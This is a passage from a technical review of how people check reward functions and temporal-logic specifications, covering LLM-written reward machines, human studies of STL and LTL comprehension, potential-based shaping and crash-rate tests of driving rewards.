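ARM-FM, a system from Creus Castanver and colleagues, uses a language model to write a more constrained kind of code, a reward machine, which is then used to train agents. A second model criticises the machine, with instructions to look for missing cases and for reward amounts that allow reward hacking, and the first model then revises it. The first model also writes the labelling functions and a short description of each machine state, which the agent receives as an extra input.

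For DoorKey, the machine gives 0.2 for picking up the key, −0.2 for losing it, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. Picking up and dropping the key therefore earns only a tiny gain, due to discounting. A person checked this machine and changed nothing, though people had to intervene in other tasks.

| Task | Problem with the model's version | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | It ignored the possibility of dropping the key | Asked for a transition back to the earlier state |
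| KeyCorridor | It gave too few intermediate rewards | Suggested rewarding progress through doors and rooms |
| Robot arm tasks | The arm grasped objects without moving them to the target | Rescaled some of the rewards |

These corrections are some of the better evidence that people can work with generated rewards. The reviewers could describe a problem in ordinary language, and the model could revise the machine. But the reviewers were researchers who knew the tasks, and at least in the robot tasks, they were responding to an agent that had already gone wrong.

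A loop that yields a net reward also went unnoticed in review. Creus Castanver and colleagues write that none of their machines has a cycle with a positive total reward. In the printed machine for the robot arm, however, approaching the object earns 0.20, grasping it earns 0.40, and letting go subtracts 0.40 and returns the machine to its starting state. The arm can repeat this cycle and gain 0.20 each time. Ignoring discounting, eight rounds earn 1.60, more than the 1.50 for completing the task. Since a person had already rescaled this machine's rewards, the error may not have come from the language model. Raising the penalty for letting go to 0.60 would remove the gain.

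The labelling functions need checking too. In a task with two locked doors, the event "entered goal room" is true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. The model labelled this an "example check" in a comment, which suggests that someone was meant to replace it. Agents still learned the task, but the same machine would reward them for reaching the wrong place if the goal room were somewhere else.

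### Stages, conditions and constants as separate parts

*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward program for a humanoid robot into stages. Each stage has its own reward code and a completion condition that determines when the stage ends. A language model revises the stages and conditions, while a numerical search called CMA-ES tunes the constants, which are kept in a separate list.

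The program for placing a box on a table 0.65 metres high has two stages and seven constants, which the table rounds.

| | Carry the box | Release it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1.46 × (box is high) × (hand is near box); 0.44 × speed of box towards target | 1.58 × (hand is away from box) |
| Penalties | 0.21 × speed of box | 0.31 × speed of box; 1.96 × speed of robot |
| Ends when | Box is within 0.20 metres of target | The episode ends |

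This is much easier to follow than GRACE's Hopper reward. A reader can see what the robot should do first, what comes next and what triggers the change. The system also keeps a library of lessons from earlier tasks, which explains why the first reward multiplies height by closeness to the hand. Rewarding height alone would favour moments when the box is unsupported in the air.

Some numbers in the program are unexplained. For example, the term for "box is high" is centred on 0.85 metres, a value the model wrote directly into the stage's code instead of in the list of constants. The value might allow for the size of the box or for clearance above the table edge.

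InterEvolve uses a single pretrained controller to convert any reward into behaviour, so it doesn't have to train a new policy for each revision, and a round takes less than an hour. Fixed criteria decide whether an attempt succeeded, and the language model can't edit them while it revises the reward. The table shows average success across eight kinds of task.

| Reward program | Success |
|---|---|
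| Written by a person | 8% |
| Written by a person, constants tuned | 18% |
| Language model's first draft | 32% |
| First draft, constants tuned | 35% |
| After four rounds of revision | 87% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the structure. Restricting programs to one stage reduced success from 87% to 45%, and leaving the constants untuned reduced it to 52%. The large improvement over the human-written program is less informative, since that program was never revised.

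The researchers also tried the finished programs on three other boxes. Average success fell to between 36% and 59%. After they adapted the programs to each box by hand, it rose to between 79% and 89%. This is direct evidence that people can usefully edit these rewards, although the people who edited them here had also designed the system.

Even when the reward program is clear, behaviour also depends on how the controller uses it. The controller favours remembered states that earn high rewards, and a separate setting controls how strongly. Raising that setting from 10 to 30 with the same reward program reduced success on a kicking task from 59% to 28%, which someone reading only the program would have no reason to expect.

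### Generated rewards for intensive care

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, compare free-form reward code with code that follows a fixed design. Their agents learned from hospital records to recommend treatment for sepsis, settings for mechanical ventilators and doses of dialysis. In the direct approach, a language model received a task description and a list of measurements and wrote a reward function in one attempt. In medR, the model had to fill in a formula:

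reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

Φ is the patient's health score, calculated before and after the step. Measurements close to their healthy range raise it, but older measurements count for less because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence that the patient is stable now. C is the intensity of the treatment, and λ sets how heavily the reward penalises it. Φ also shrinks over time to discourage unnecessarily long stays.

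The researchers estimated how well each policy would have done by reweighting the records of what clinicians did. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Source of the reward or decisions | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own decisions | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Direct code from GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Direct code from Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

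GPT-4 with the fixed design beat the newer GPT-5 without it on all three tasks, but the 95% confidence intervals for dialysis overlap widely (medR's runs from −52.7 to −16.5). In sepsis, a simple hand-written reward based on a standard measure of organ failure scored −13.1, nearly as good as medR. The comparison also favours medR because medR generated several candidates and selected the best, while the direct approach had one attempt.

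A larger problem is that the scores come from another reward, which the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote. They measure how well policies satisfied that reward, but don't directly measure whether patients would have lived longer. Clinicians checked which measurements medR used and why, but the paper doesn't describe them checking the code.

The fixed design also lets a reader find errors with a few lines of algebra, which would be difficult with an arbitrary program. Over a whole stay, the health terms cancel except for the first and last. If two patients start alike, stay equally long, receive the same treatment and end in the same condition, the agent earns no more in total for one who recovers on the first day than for one who recovers on the last. The shrinking health score therefore doesn't force an agent to stabilise patients early, although Xu and colleagues write that it does.

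### Is code inherently interpretable?

Code specifies exactly how to calculate a reward, but people may still not understand it. The timer program is long, the Hopper program has unnamed inputs and unexplained constants, and the comments in both were written by the model that wrote the code. A colleague can ask the designer of a hand-written reward why a penalty is 2.5, but with evolved code, the best explanation may be that this version scored well. Evolved formulas and learned reward trees have the same problem.

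Stronger models would probably make fewer coding mistakes than GPT-4o, which both GRACE and ARM-FM used. But even a stronger model couldn't determine from the demonstrations alone whether an unstarted timer should count.

Having the model write rewards in a small, restricted language leaves less code to read. Memery and Subr have a model build rewards from a few named events, joined by words such as AND, NOT and AFTER. Their example for the pool goal "Pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion" has five conditions. One requires the cue ball to curve around the black ball, and another requires it to finish near a particular spot. The goal mentions neither, which is easy to notice in a program this short.

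A language model also writes the detectors for these events. Many of the candidate detectors contained arbitrary thresholds, such as a cue-ball speed above 0.2, and almost always gave the same output. Memery and Subr warn that a detector can score high during the search and still be invalid. They also ran a study in which 100 people rated descriptions of videos, but the participants never saw the reward programs.

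Code has a practical advantage because engineers can test it as well as read it. They can run the timer reward on 50 phrasings of the same instruction, compare the results with the correct times and fix the line that fails. If a language model later rewrites the reward, the same tests can catch a mistake that returns. But a test can only check a requirement that somebody has thought of. Running the pool program would confirm that it rewards a curved shot, but someone would still have to ask why a curved shot should earn a reward.

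## Checking a specification by reading it

Researchers often call formulas, reward trees and generated code interpretable, but they rarely check whether other people can interpret them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable. None tested this claim on anyone other than their own authors. Three cited relevant social-science research but did not use it in their methods.

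One formula they quote from this literature requires the speed in the y direction to stay at or above 3.31 between times 473 and 490 if z stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491. Otherwise, y must be below 10.54 at some point between times 473 and 491. An engineer could translate the formula into English like this and still not know whether it describes the behaviour they want.

Some researchers measure the length of a specification instead of testing how well people can read it. *Guided by Stars* (2025), for example, reports the average numbers of nodes and distinct variables in learned temporal-logic formulas as "readability statistics". Very long formulas are surely hard to read, but experiments suggest that people also struggle to check fairly short ones.

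### Does the rule guarantee a win?

Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to check STL specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it avoids the red players, reaches the flag and brings it home. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, then decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They chose from three answers, which the table illustrates with made-up rules for a flag ten steps away.

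| Correct answer | Example of a rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Always avoid the red players, reach the flag within 20 steps and bring it home within 20 more | Every plan that follows the rule wins |
| Invalid, because no plan can satisfy it | Reach the flag within 3 steps | The flag is too far away |
| Invalid, because blue can lose | Reach the flag within 20 steps and bring it home within 20 more | The agent may run into a red player |

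Each participant judged 30 cases and earned more money for correct answers. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications. They usually recognised valid ones, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking after finding one winning plan. The last rule in the table allows the agent either to walk around the red players and fetch the flag or to walk straight into them, and the first plan is the natural one to imagine.

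The experiment used three formats: the raw formula, an English version with indented lines, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only reason people made mistakes. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, though accuracy was slightly lower for the more complex specifications. However, all the specifications were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

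Self-rated familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with score (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally confident when right and when wrong. An expert reviewer's confidence would therefore be little evidence that the reviewer is right. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

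### Making readers work through examples

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, making them look for bad ones might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with 55 people and a similar game. The agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants judged ten specifications each, and this time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

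One group only had to answer. Two other groups first had to draw routes for the agent that satisfied the specification. They needed three routes on which the agent won before answering "valid", or one on which it lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
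| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing routes nearly doubled the time people spent but did not clearly improve their judgement, at least in a single session.

The routes people drew help explain why. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, so some people had misunderstood the rules. But understanding the rules wasn't enough, because when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. This makes sense, since someone can draw three winning routes that a flawed specification allows and then approve it without noticing that other allowed routes fail.

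One participant used a better strategy and imagined a robot trying to get caught, then checked whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or recruiting lawyers, compliance officers and others who do this for a living. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that reviewers can't approve them all.

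Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier study, but this doesn't mean that people or methods had improved, because the earlier study offered three possible answers and the later one offered two. Someone guessing evenly would score 33% with three answers and 50% with two. If people either knew the answer or guessed evenly, they knew about 18% of the answers in the earlier study and about 30% in the later one. These figures are rough, because the bias towards approval shows that people did not guess evenly.

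Other differences make the comparison even less reliable. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, which probably raised the average. Their specifications were longer (43 to 97 symbols), which may have lowered it. In the earlier study, participants who correctly rejected a specification could still lose the point by choosing the wrong reason.

The results of the two studies also differ in some details. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity with formal methods or of the specification's validity, but only seven of their participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from familiarity.

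An accuracy of 65% is too low for most practical purposes. If a reviewer checked five requirements for a robot at that accuracy, and the errors were independent, the reviewer would judge all five correctly only about 12% of the time. Adding reviewers would help less if they tended to overlook the same failures.

### Misreading and miswriting formulas

Checking a specification involves understanding what it means and then working out what it allows. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the first and easier task. They began the project after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL) and nobody else seemed to notice.

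They asked students on a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the proportion of wrong answers.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was about twice as error-prone as reading them, which supports giving people a formula to check instead of asking them to write one. But even the researchers misread about one short formula in seven, and a designer who writes the wrong formula may misread it the same way when checking it.

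The next table shows four common types of error, illustrated with DoorKey. The counts cover all three groups.

| Error | Example | When reading | When writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out or adding "always" | Writing open → F closed when the rule should be G(open → F closed) | 22 | 64 |
| Applying a condition at the wrong time | Writing F unlock ∧ F goal, which loses the order in F(unlock ∧ F goal) | 24 | 17 |
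| Thinking that "until" doesn't require the second event | Believing that ¬unlock U pickup allows the agent never to pick up the key | 34 | 2 |
| Thinking that "until" requires the first condition to end | Believing that "carry the key until the door is unlocked" requires the agent to let go of the key | 21 | 0 |

The first error, omitting the outer "always", can make a safety rule useless. The fire-door rule then applies only to the first step, when the door is shut. Every run therefore satisfies the rule, even one where the agent leaves the door open for the rest of the episode.

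Another error, which appeared 42 times when people wrote formulas, could let the key loop back in. Suppose a designer wants the agent to pick up the key exactly once and writes

F(pickup ∧ X G ¬pickup)

where X means "at the next step". The formula requires a pickup with no others after it. But an agent that picks up the key ten times and then stops also satisfies it, because no pickup follows the tenth. To rule this out, the designer has to require that there are no more pickups after any pickup:

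F pickup ∧ G(pickup → X G ¬pickup)

Greenman and colleagues' participants also judged whether particular runs satisfied particular formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that people had more trouble recognising runs that broke a formula than runs that satisfied it. This resembles the bias towards approval in Siu and colleagues' own experiment, though Greenman and colleagues' participants had studied LTL and only had to consider one run at a time.

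Siu and colleagues also describe earlier studies of Z, a formal language for specifying software. In one, students on a specification course correctly interpreted 89% of individual symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. In another set of studies, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes relied on everyday assumptions instead of logic, especially when the specification referred to familiar objects. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

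Readable rewards deliberately use familiar names, and a reader may take a name to mean more than the rule specifies. For example, a reader who sees "unlock door" may picture an agent unlocking a door and walking through it, although the rule requires only that the agent unlock the door.

### Menus and written explanations

People without training in logic can do much better when the language is restricted. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system for finding video clips of a simulated car on a motorway. Users choose from menus to describe how a clip starts, how it ends and what changes or stays the same in between. The software converts their choices into an LTL formula and finds matching clips. For example, a user can ask for clips in which the car moves from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another car.

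Forty people recruited online had about ten minutes of training and then answered six multiple-choice questions, matching menu queries to written descriptions or videos. On four questions, about 90% of people chose correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also beat chance on the other two.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can use simple statements about time, though the menus probably helped a lot. In pilot studies, when people could ask for clips in their own words, they made requests that were too vague for the software, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log". The menus prevented this and also ruled out deep nesting. Most of the remaining mistakes came from confusing relative positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

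The questions were also easier than those in the STL experiments, because participants had to recognise which query matched a clip or description but did not have to consider every clip the query would allow. A person could match "starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4" to its description without noticing that the query allows the car to crash along the way.

In a smaller study, 13 graduate students looked for a fault in a driving agent. The agent began trying to hit other cars after it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Four of the eight students who used the menus gave the exact trigger in their final answer, compared with one of the five who watched preselected clips. However, four of those five had proposed the right trigger earlier, and some abandoned it because they couldn't find clips to test it. The numbers are small, but they suggest asking precise questions can help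 people test an idea they already have.

Written explanations might help with more complicated formulas. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret LTL formulas with and without descriptions from a language model, then used the experience to improve their prompts. Kung, Punuru and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL*, continued this work with a pilot study and a classroom study. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes explanations that match each part of a formula to the part of the English requirement it came from, and discusses software that draws formulas as timelines.

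A timeline could make some errors obvious. If the fire-door rule were missing its outer "always", the timeline would show a condition on the first step and nothing afterwards. An explanation that matches the formula to the requirement could show that no part of the formula corresponds to "whenever".

Siu and colleagues' English format did not significantly improve accuracy, so translating the symbols into English is unlikely to be enough. A more useful explanation might describe a bad run that the formula allows. A language model explaining the formula might describe what the designer probably meant instead of what the formula requires, and someone who can't read the formula has no easy way to notice the difference.

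### Explaining a reward

Experiments on explaining rewards come closer to testing whether people can check a reward function. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared several ways of explaining an agent's reward to people. As the reward included more features, people understood it less well and their mental workload rose. Giving people the reward directly worked well for both simple and complicated rewards, but full or nearly full information increased their workload. Summaries that grouped related features were the next most effective and required less effort when the reward was complicated.

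This result favours readable rewards, since people can only be shown a reward in a form they can follow. It also suggests a limit, because some generated reward programs have dozens of lines, whereas a DoorKey table has only five amounts. Readers of the longer programs may need a summary, which could leave out the detail that is wrong.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured this trade-off in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. In one experiment, 51 people saw coloured maps of a 5×5 grid. Each square had a reward between −1 and 1, but the map could group several squares under one colour. If a map groups two squares worth 0.8 and 0.4, for example, the best single estimate for both is 0.6. The average squared error, which the researchers call distortion, is 0.04. More colours can reduce distortion but make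 the map more complex.

Participants answered two kinds of question, one of which asked them to rank features by importance. The score for this ranking is the number of pairwise rankings the participant shares with the true reward, divided by the number of distinct pairwise rankings in the two sets combined. Suppose the true order in DoorKey is goal, unlock door, pick up key, and a participant swaps the last two. The participant shares two pairwise rankings with the true order, and the combined set contains four, so the score is 0.5.

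The other question asked for the best route from start to goal. Its score is

1 − (best return − participant's return) ÷ (best return − worst return)

If the best route earns 5, the worst earns −3 and the participant's route earns 3, the score is 1 − 2 ÷ 8 = 0.75. This tests prediction directly, because participants have to work out from the reward which behaviour it favours.

Both scores fell as distortion rose, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for ranking on the two grids, and −0.68 and −0.63 for choosing a route. More complex maps increased workload significantly on one grid but not on the other. In a further experiment with 47 people, where the reward depended on colours, distortion was again associated with worse rankings, but not significantly with worse routes. Sanneman and colleagues conclude that the way explanations are drawn also matters.

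As expected, less accurate maps led to worse answers. The more useful result is that ranking features and choosing good behaviour do not always go together. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from a statistical analysis of ways to measure agreement between a person's reward and an agent's. The analysis separates agreement about features and weights from agreement about behaviour. A reader could therefore know that reaching the green tile is worth more than anything else in the DoorKey table and still fail to predict the key loop.

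Named features can also help people correct a reward without reading its formula. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright in every demonstration but moves it past a laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person was just concentrating on the cup.

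Their method identifies features that vary more than expected across demonstrations, shows the person which ones are unclear, and prompts them for new demonstrations that take those features into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after these explanations than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The person only has to answer a question about the laptop, which is much easier than finding a missing term in a formula. But the method can only prompt people about features already on its list.

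### From constraints to rewards

The STL experiments tested constraints on plans, which are checked differently from rewards. A constraint divides plans into allowed and forbidden ones, so a reviewer can reject the constraint after finding one allowed plan that loses. A reward gives every plan a score. In DoorKey, an agent that picks up the key then does nothing earns 2, but this is not a fault, because completing the task earns more. To fault a reward, the reviewer has to find bad behaviour that earns more than the intended behaviour, or nearly as much.

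To find the flaw in this reward function by reading it, a reader has to think of a run that no sensible person would perform and add up its rewards. With the original penalty of 1 for dropping the key, an agent that goes straight to the tile earns 15 without discounting. An agent that drops the key and picks it up again ten times on the way earns 25.

The bias towards approval could easily carry over to reward functions. A reader who imagines the agent fetching the key, opening the door and reaching the tile will see that this plan earns a large reward, and may stop checking there. Finding one good plan that earns a large reward is a weak test of the reward function, just as finding one winning plan is a weak test of a constraint.

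Rewards could be easier to check in some respects. A reward doesn't have to forbid every bad plan, as long as better plans earn sufficiently higher rewards. With some formats, the reader can also follow a definite procedure, such as adding up the rewards around each cycle of a reward machine. Participants in the STL experiments had no comparable procedure for listing the ways to lose.

The experiments also gave participants a fully defined goal, so every question had a correct answer. Someone reviewing a real reward must also work out what they want, including whether the door is a fire door. But a building manager who knows about fire doors might notice a problem that a participant in an unfamiliar game would miss. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who know the task would be more useful to study.

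Neither STL experiment compared formulas with a neural network. An accuracy of 45% or 65% contradicts the claim that formulas are inherently easy to check, but people might do even worse at checking a neural reward model by trying different inputs.

Research on symbolic rewards provides little evidence from independent readers. The Zhou and Li, GRACE and FLORA studies tested no readers, and the people who found faults in reward trees had designed the method.

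Siu and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to test rewards. Researchers could give people a set of reward machines, some with a loop that an agent could repeat to collect more reward, and ask which behaviour would collect the most reward in each. A second group could use tools for testing inputs to examine neural rewards that encourage the same behaviour. The set would need to include machines without such a loop, because otherwise someone who reported a loop in every machine would appear accurate.

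## Checking a specification with calculations and human judgements

People often approve flawed reward formulas after reading them, so it makes sense to check part of a specification by calculation. With an explicit reward, an engineer can test for reward loops, remove terms that don't affect the best behaviour, and calculate how much risk the reward makes worth taking. People can then judge examples of behaviour instead of the formula.

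### Testing the extra rewards for loops

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the theorem behind potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. The main idea of the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the added rewards come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

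Every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If episodes end, the designer has to set Φ to 0 in the final state, or the total will also depend on where the agent stops.

The same cancellation prevents an agent from accumulating reward by going in loops. Suppose a designer gives a simulated cyclist a reward of 1 for every metre it moves towards a goal and no penalty for moving away. The cyclist can then earn 5 per lap by riding in a circle that takes it 5 metres closer to the goal and then 5 metres further away. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the cyclist gains 5 in the first half of the circle and loses 5 in the second.

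The engineer can therefore check whether the extra rewards around every cycle add up to zero, ignoring discounting. If they don't, no choice of Φ could have produced them. The original DoorKey amounts fail this test because of the key loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can be sure of leaving the best policy unchanged only if the added rewards are potential-based.

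Discounting complicates the test. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = −10 in some state, an agent that stands still there earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. A script that searched for cycles with a positive total would flag standing still. But the agent would earn the same discounted total of 10 from these extra rewards whether it stood still forever or did anything else from that state, so they give it no reason to stay.

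The test applies only to rewards that the designer added to help the agent learn, because the designer may have intended the task reward to have a positive cycle, as in the lap-running task. The designer therefore has to keep the two kinds of reward separate. Even then, the test can't show whether the task reward is right.

### Rewriting a reward in a simpler form

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use the theorem in reverse. They start with a reward that is hard to read and search for a potential that makes it simpler without changing how it ranks policies. Their method has two parts:

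- a rule for which rewards count as equivalent, in this case those that differ only by potential-based shaping;
- a cost that measures how hard a reward is to read, such as the average size of the rewards or the average change from one step to the next.

A small neural network represents Φ, and training adjusts it to lower the cost. The method only needs to calculate the original reward, so it would work on a neural reward model as well as on a long program.

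Suppose a program gives 1 for each step towards the green tile, −1 for each step away and 2 for the last step onto it. Without discounting, this is a reward of 1 for reaching the tile plus shaping based on distance, so removing the shaping leaves a single number to check.

A reward function may have more than one simple version. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching the tile ranks policies the same way as a penalty of 0.01 for every step before the last, though a reader could take the first as a request to arrive and the second as a request to hurry. Jenner and Gleave suggest using several measures of simplicity and letting the user choose among the results.

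They tested the method on a 10×10 grid with a reward of 1 for one goal square. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, including random potentials, and the method recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also worked on a grid where the original reward favoured a particular path.

Reward models trained on simulated demonstrations and comparisons were harder to make readable. On the grids, their simplified versions still looked noisy. In another task, where a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, the simplified rewards were clearer than the originals but still noisy. Since no potential could remove this noise, the models had probably learned something other than a complicated version of the correct reward.

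Jenner and Gleave judged the results by looking at plots and didn't test other readers. They also warn that equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from. An engineer could work out the best policy from a simplified version of the DoorKey reward but miss the penalty that makes a half-trained agent avoid the door. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. Using more of these changes could simplify a reward further, but the result might mislead readers about what the original would encourage in another environment.

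Engineers can also calculate how far apart two rewards are. EPIC, a distance that Gleave and co-workers introduced in 2021, removes the effect of shaping from both rewards and then measures how closely they correlate. It could be useful when a language model rewrites a reward that people have already approved, because a distance near zero would suggest that the rewrite changed little on the transitions compared. But as Jenner and Gleave point out, EPIC cannot show that a reward is correct unless the engineer already has a correct reward to compare it with.

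### Calculating the risk that a reward accepts

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for reward functions that don't need a correct reward to compare against. They applied the checks to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, usually with help from their authors.

| What to check | Result or example |
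|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane |
| Does it rank trajectories correctly when people agree on the order? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause |
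| Does a trained agent exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, though one team's racing cars stuck to the centre of the track |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | A reward for progress alone ignores passengers' comfort |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
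| Does the paper describe the whole problem, including the discount factor and when episodes end? | 1 of 10 did |

Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping explicitly separated it from the task reward, so a reader would have had to guess which terms were shaping before applying Ng and colleagues' test.

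The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives safely for half its trip and then crashes. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but most of the rewards gave the car that crashes a higher return. When the bonus for progress is large and the penalty for crashing is modest, the bonus for half a trip can exceed the penalty.

The third check uses the same idea to find an acceptable crash rate. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and crashing halfway has a return of −50. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when

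10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving whenever fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into distance:

kilometres per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip

The 0.5 accounts for the half of the route that the car covers before it crashes. At p = 5/6 there are five successful trips for each crash, so with 10-kilometre trips, a crash every 55 kilometres is acceptable under the reward. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to lower the return for crashing from −50 to about −1,000,000. Someone reading the original reward might well think that a penalty of five times the value of a trip was severe.

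The published rewards had the same problem. Even under the strictest one, the acceptable crash rate was about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, which they say shouldn't be judged by real-road standards.

A very large penalty can teach an inexperienced agent to stay parked, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend starting with a better policy, or using a smaller penalty early in training and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Both methods keep the final objective separate from the help the agent needs to learn.

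These calculations need only a few returns, and they revealed serious faults in peer-reviewed work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that driving researchers still give too little attention to reward design. But the calculations test only the cases somebody chooses, so a reward could pass the crash test and still encourage driving that blocks an ambulance.

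### Comparing returns with people's rankings

Muslimani and co-workers extend this kind of comparison to many trajectories at once. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduce the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking matches a person's. For every pair the person has compared, software checks whether the returns give the same order. The coefficient is

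σ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q is the number in the opposite order, X₀ is the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

Their driving example uses the returns from the crash calculation and adds a gamble between success and a crash.

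| Option | Expected return | Rank by return | Likely human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe trip, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only about the gamble and staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. If the reward had given those two options the same return, the coefficient would have been 5 ÷ √(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

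If the designer lowers the return for a crash to −100, the gamble's average return becomes −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But a gamble with a 5% chance of a crash would still average 4.5, so it would rank above staying parked. The person might also consider a 5% chance far too dangerous, but nobody asked them to compare that gamble with staying parked. A coefficient of 1 shows agreement only on the pairs that people compared.

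Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions, because it adds the same amount to both returns. If one DoorKey run starts beside the key and another starts across the room, shaping could change which run has the higher return, and therefore the coefficient.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent on a 4×4 grid tries to spend as much time as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and chose which of two reward functions better matched it.

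| What participants saw | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficients and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The first row gives some of the most direct evidence on whether people can check a reward by reading it. These rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and the readers had relevant training. Random guessing would have been right half the time. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

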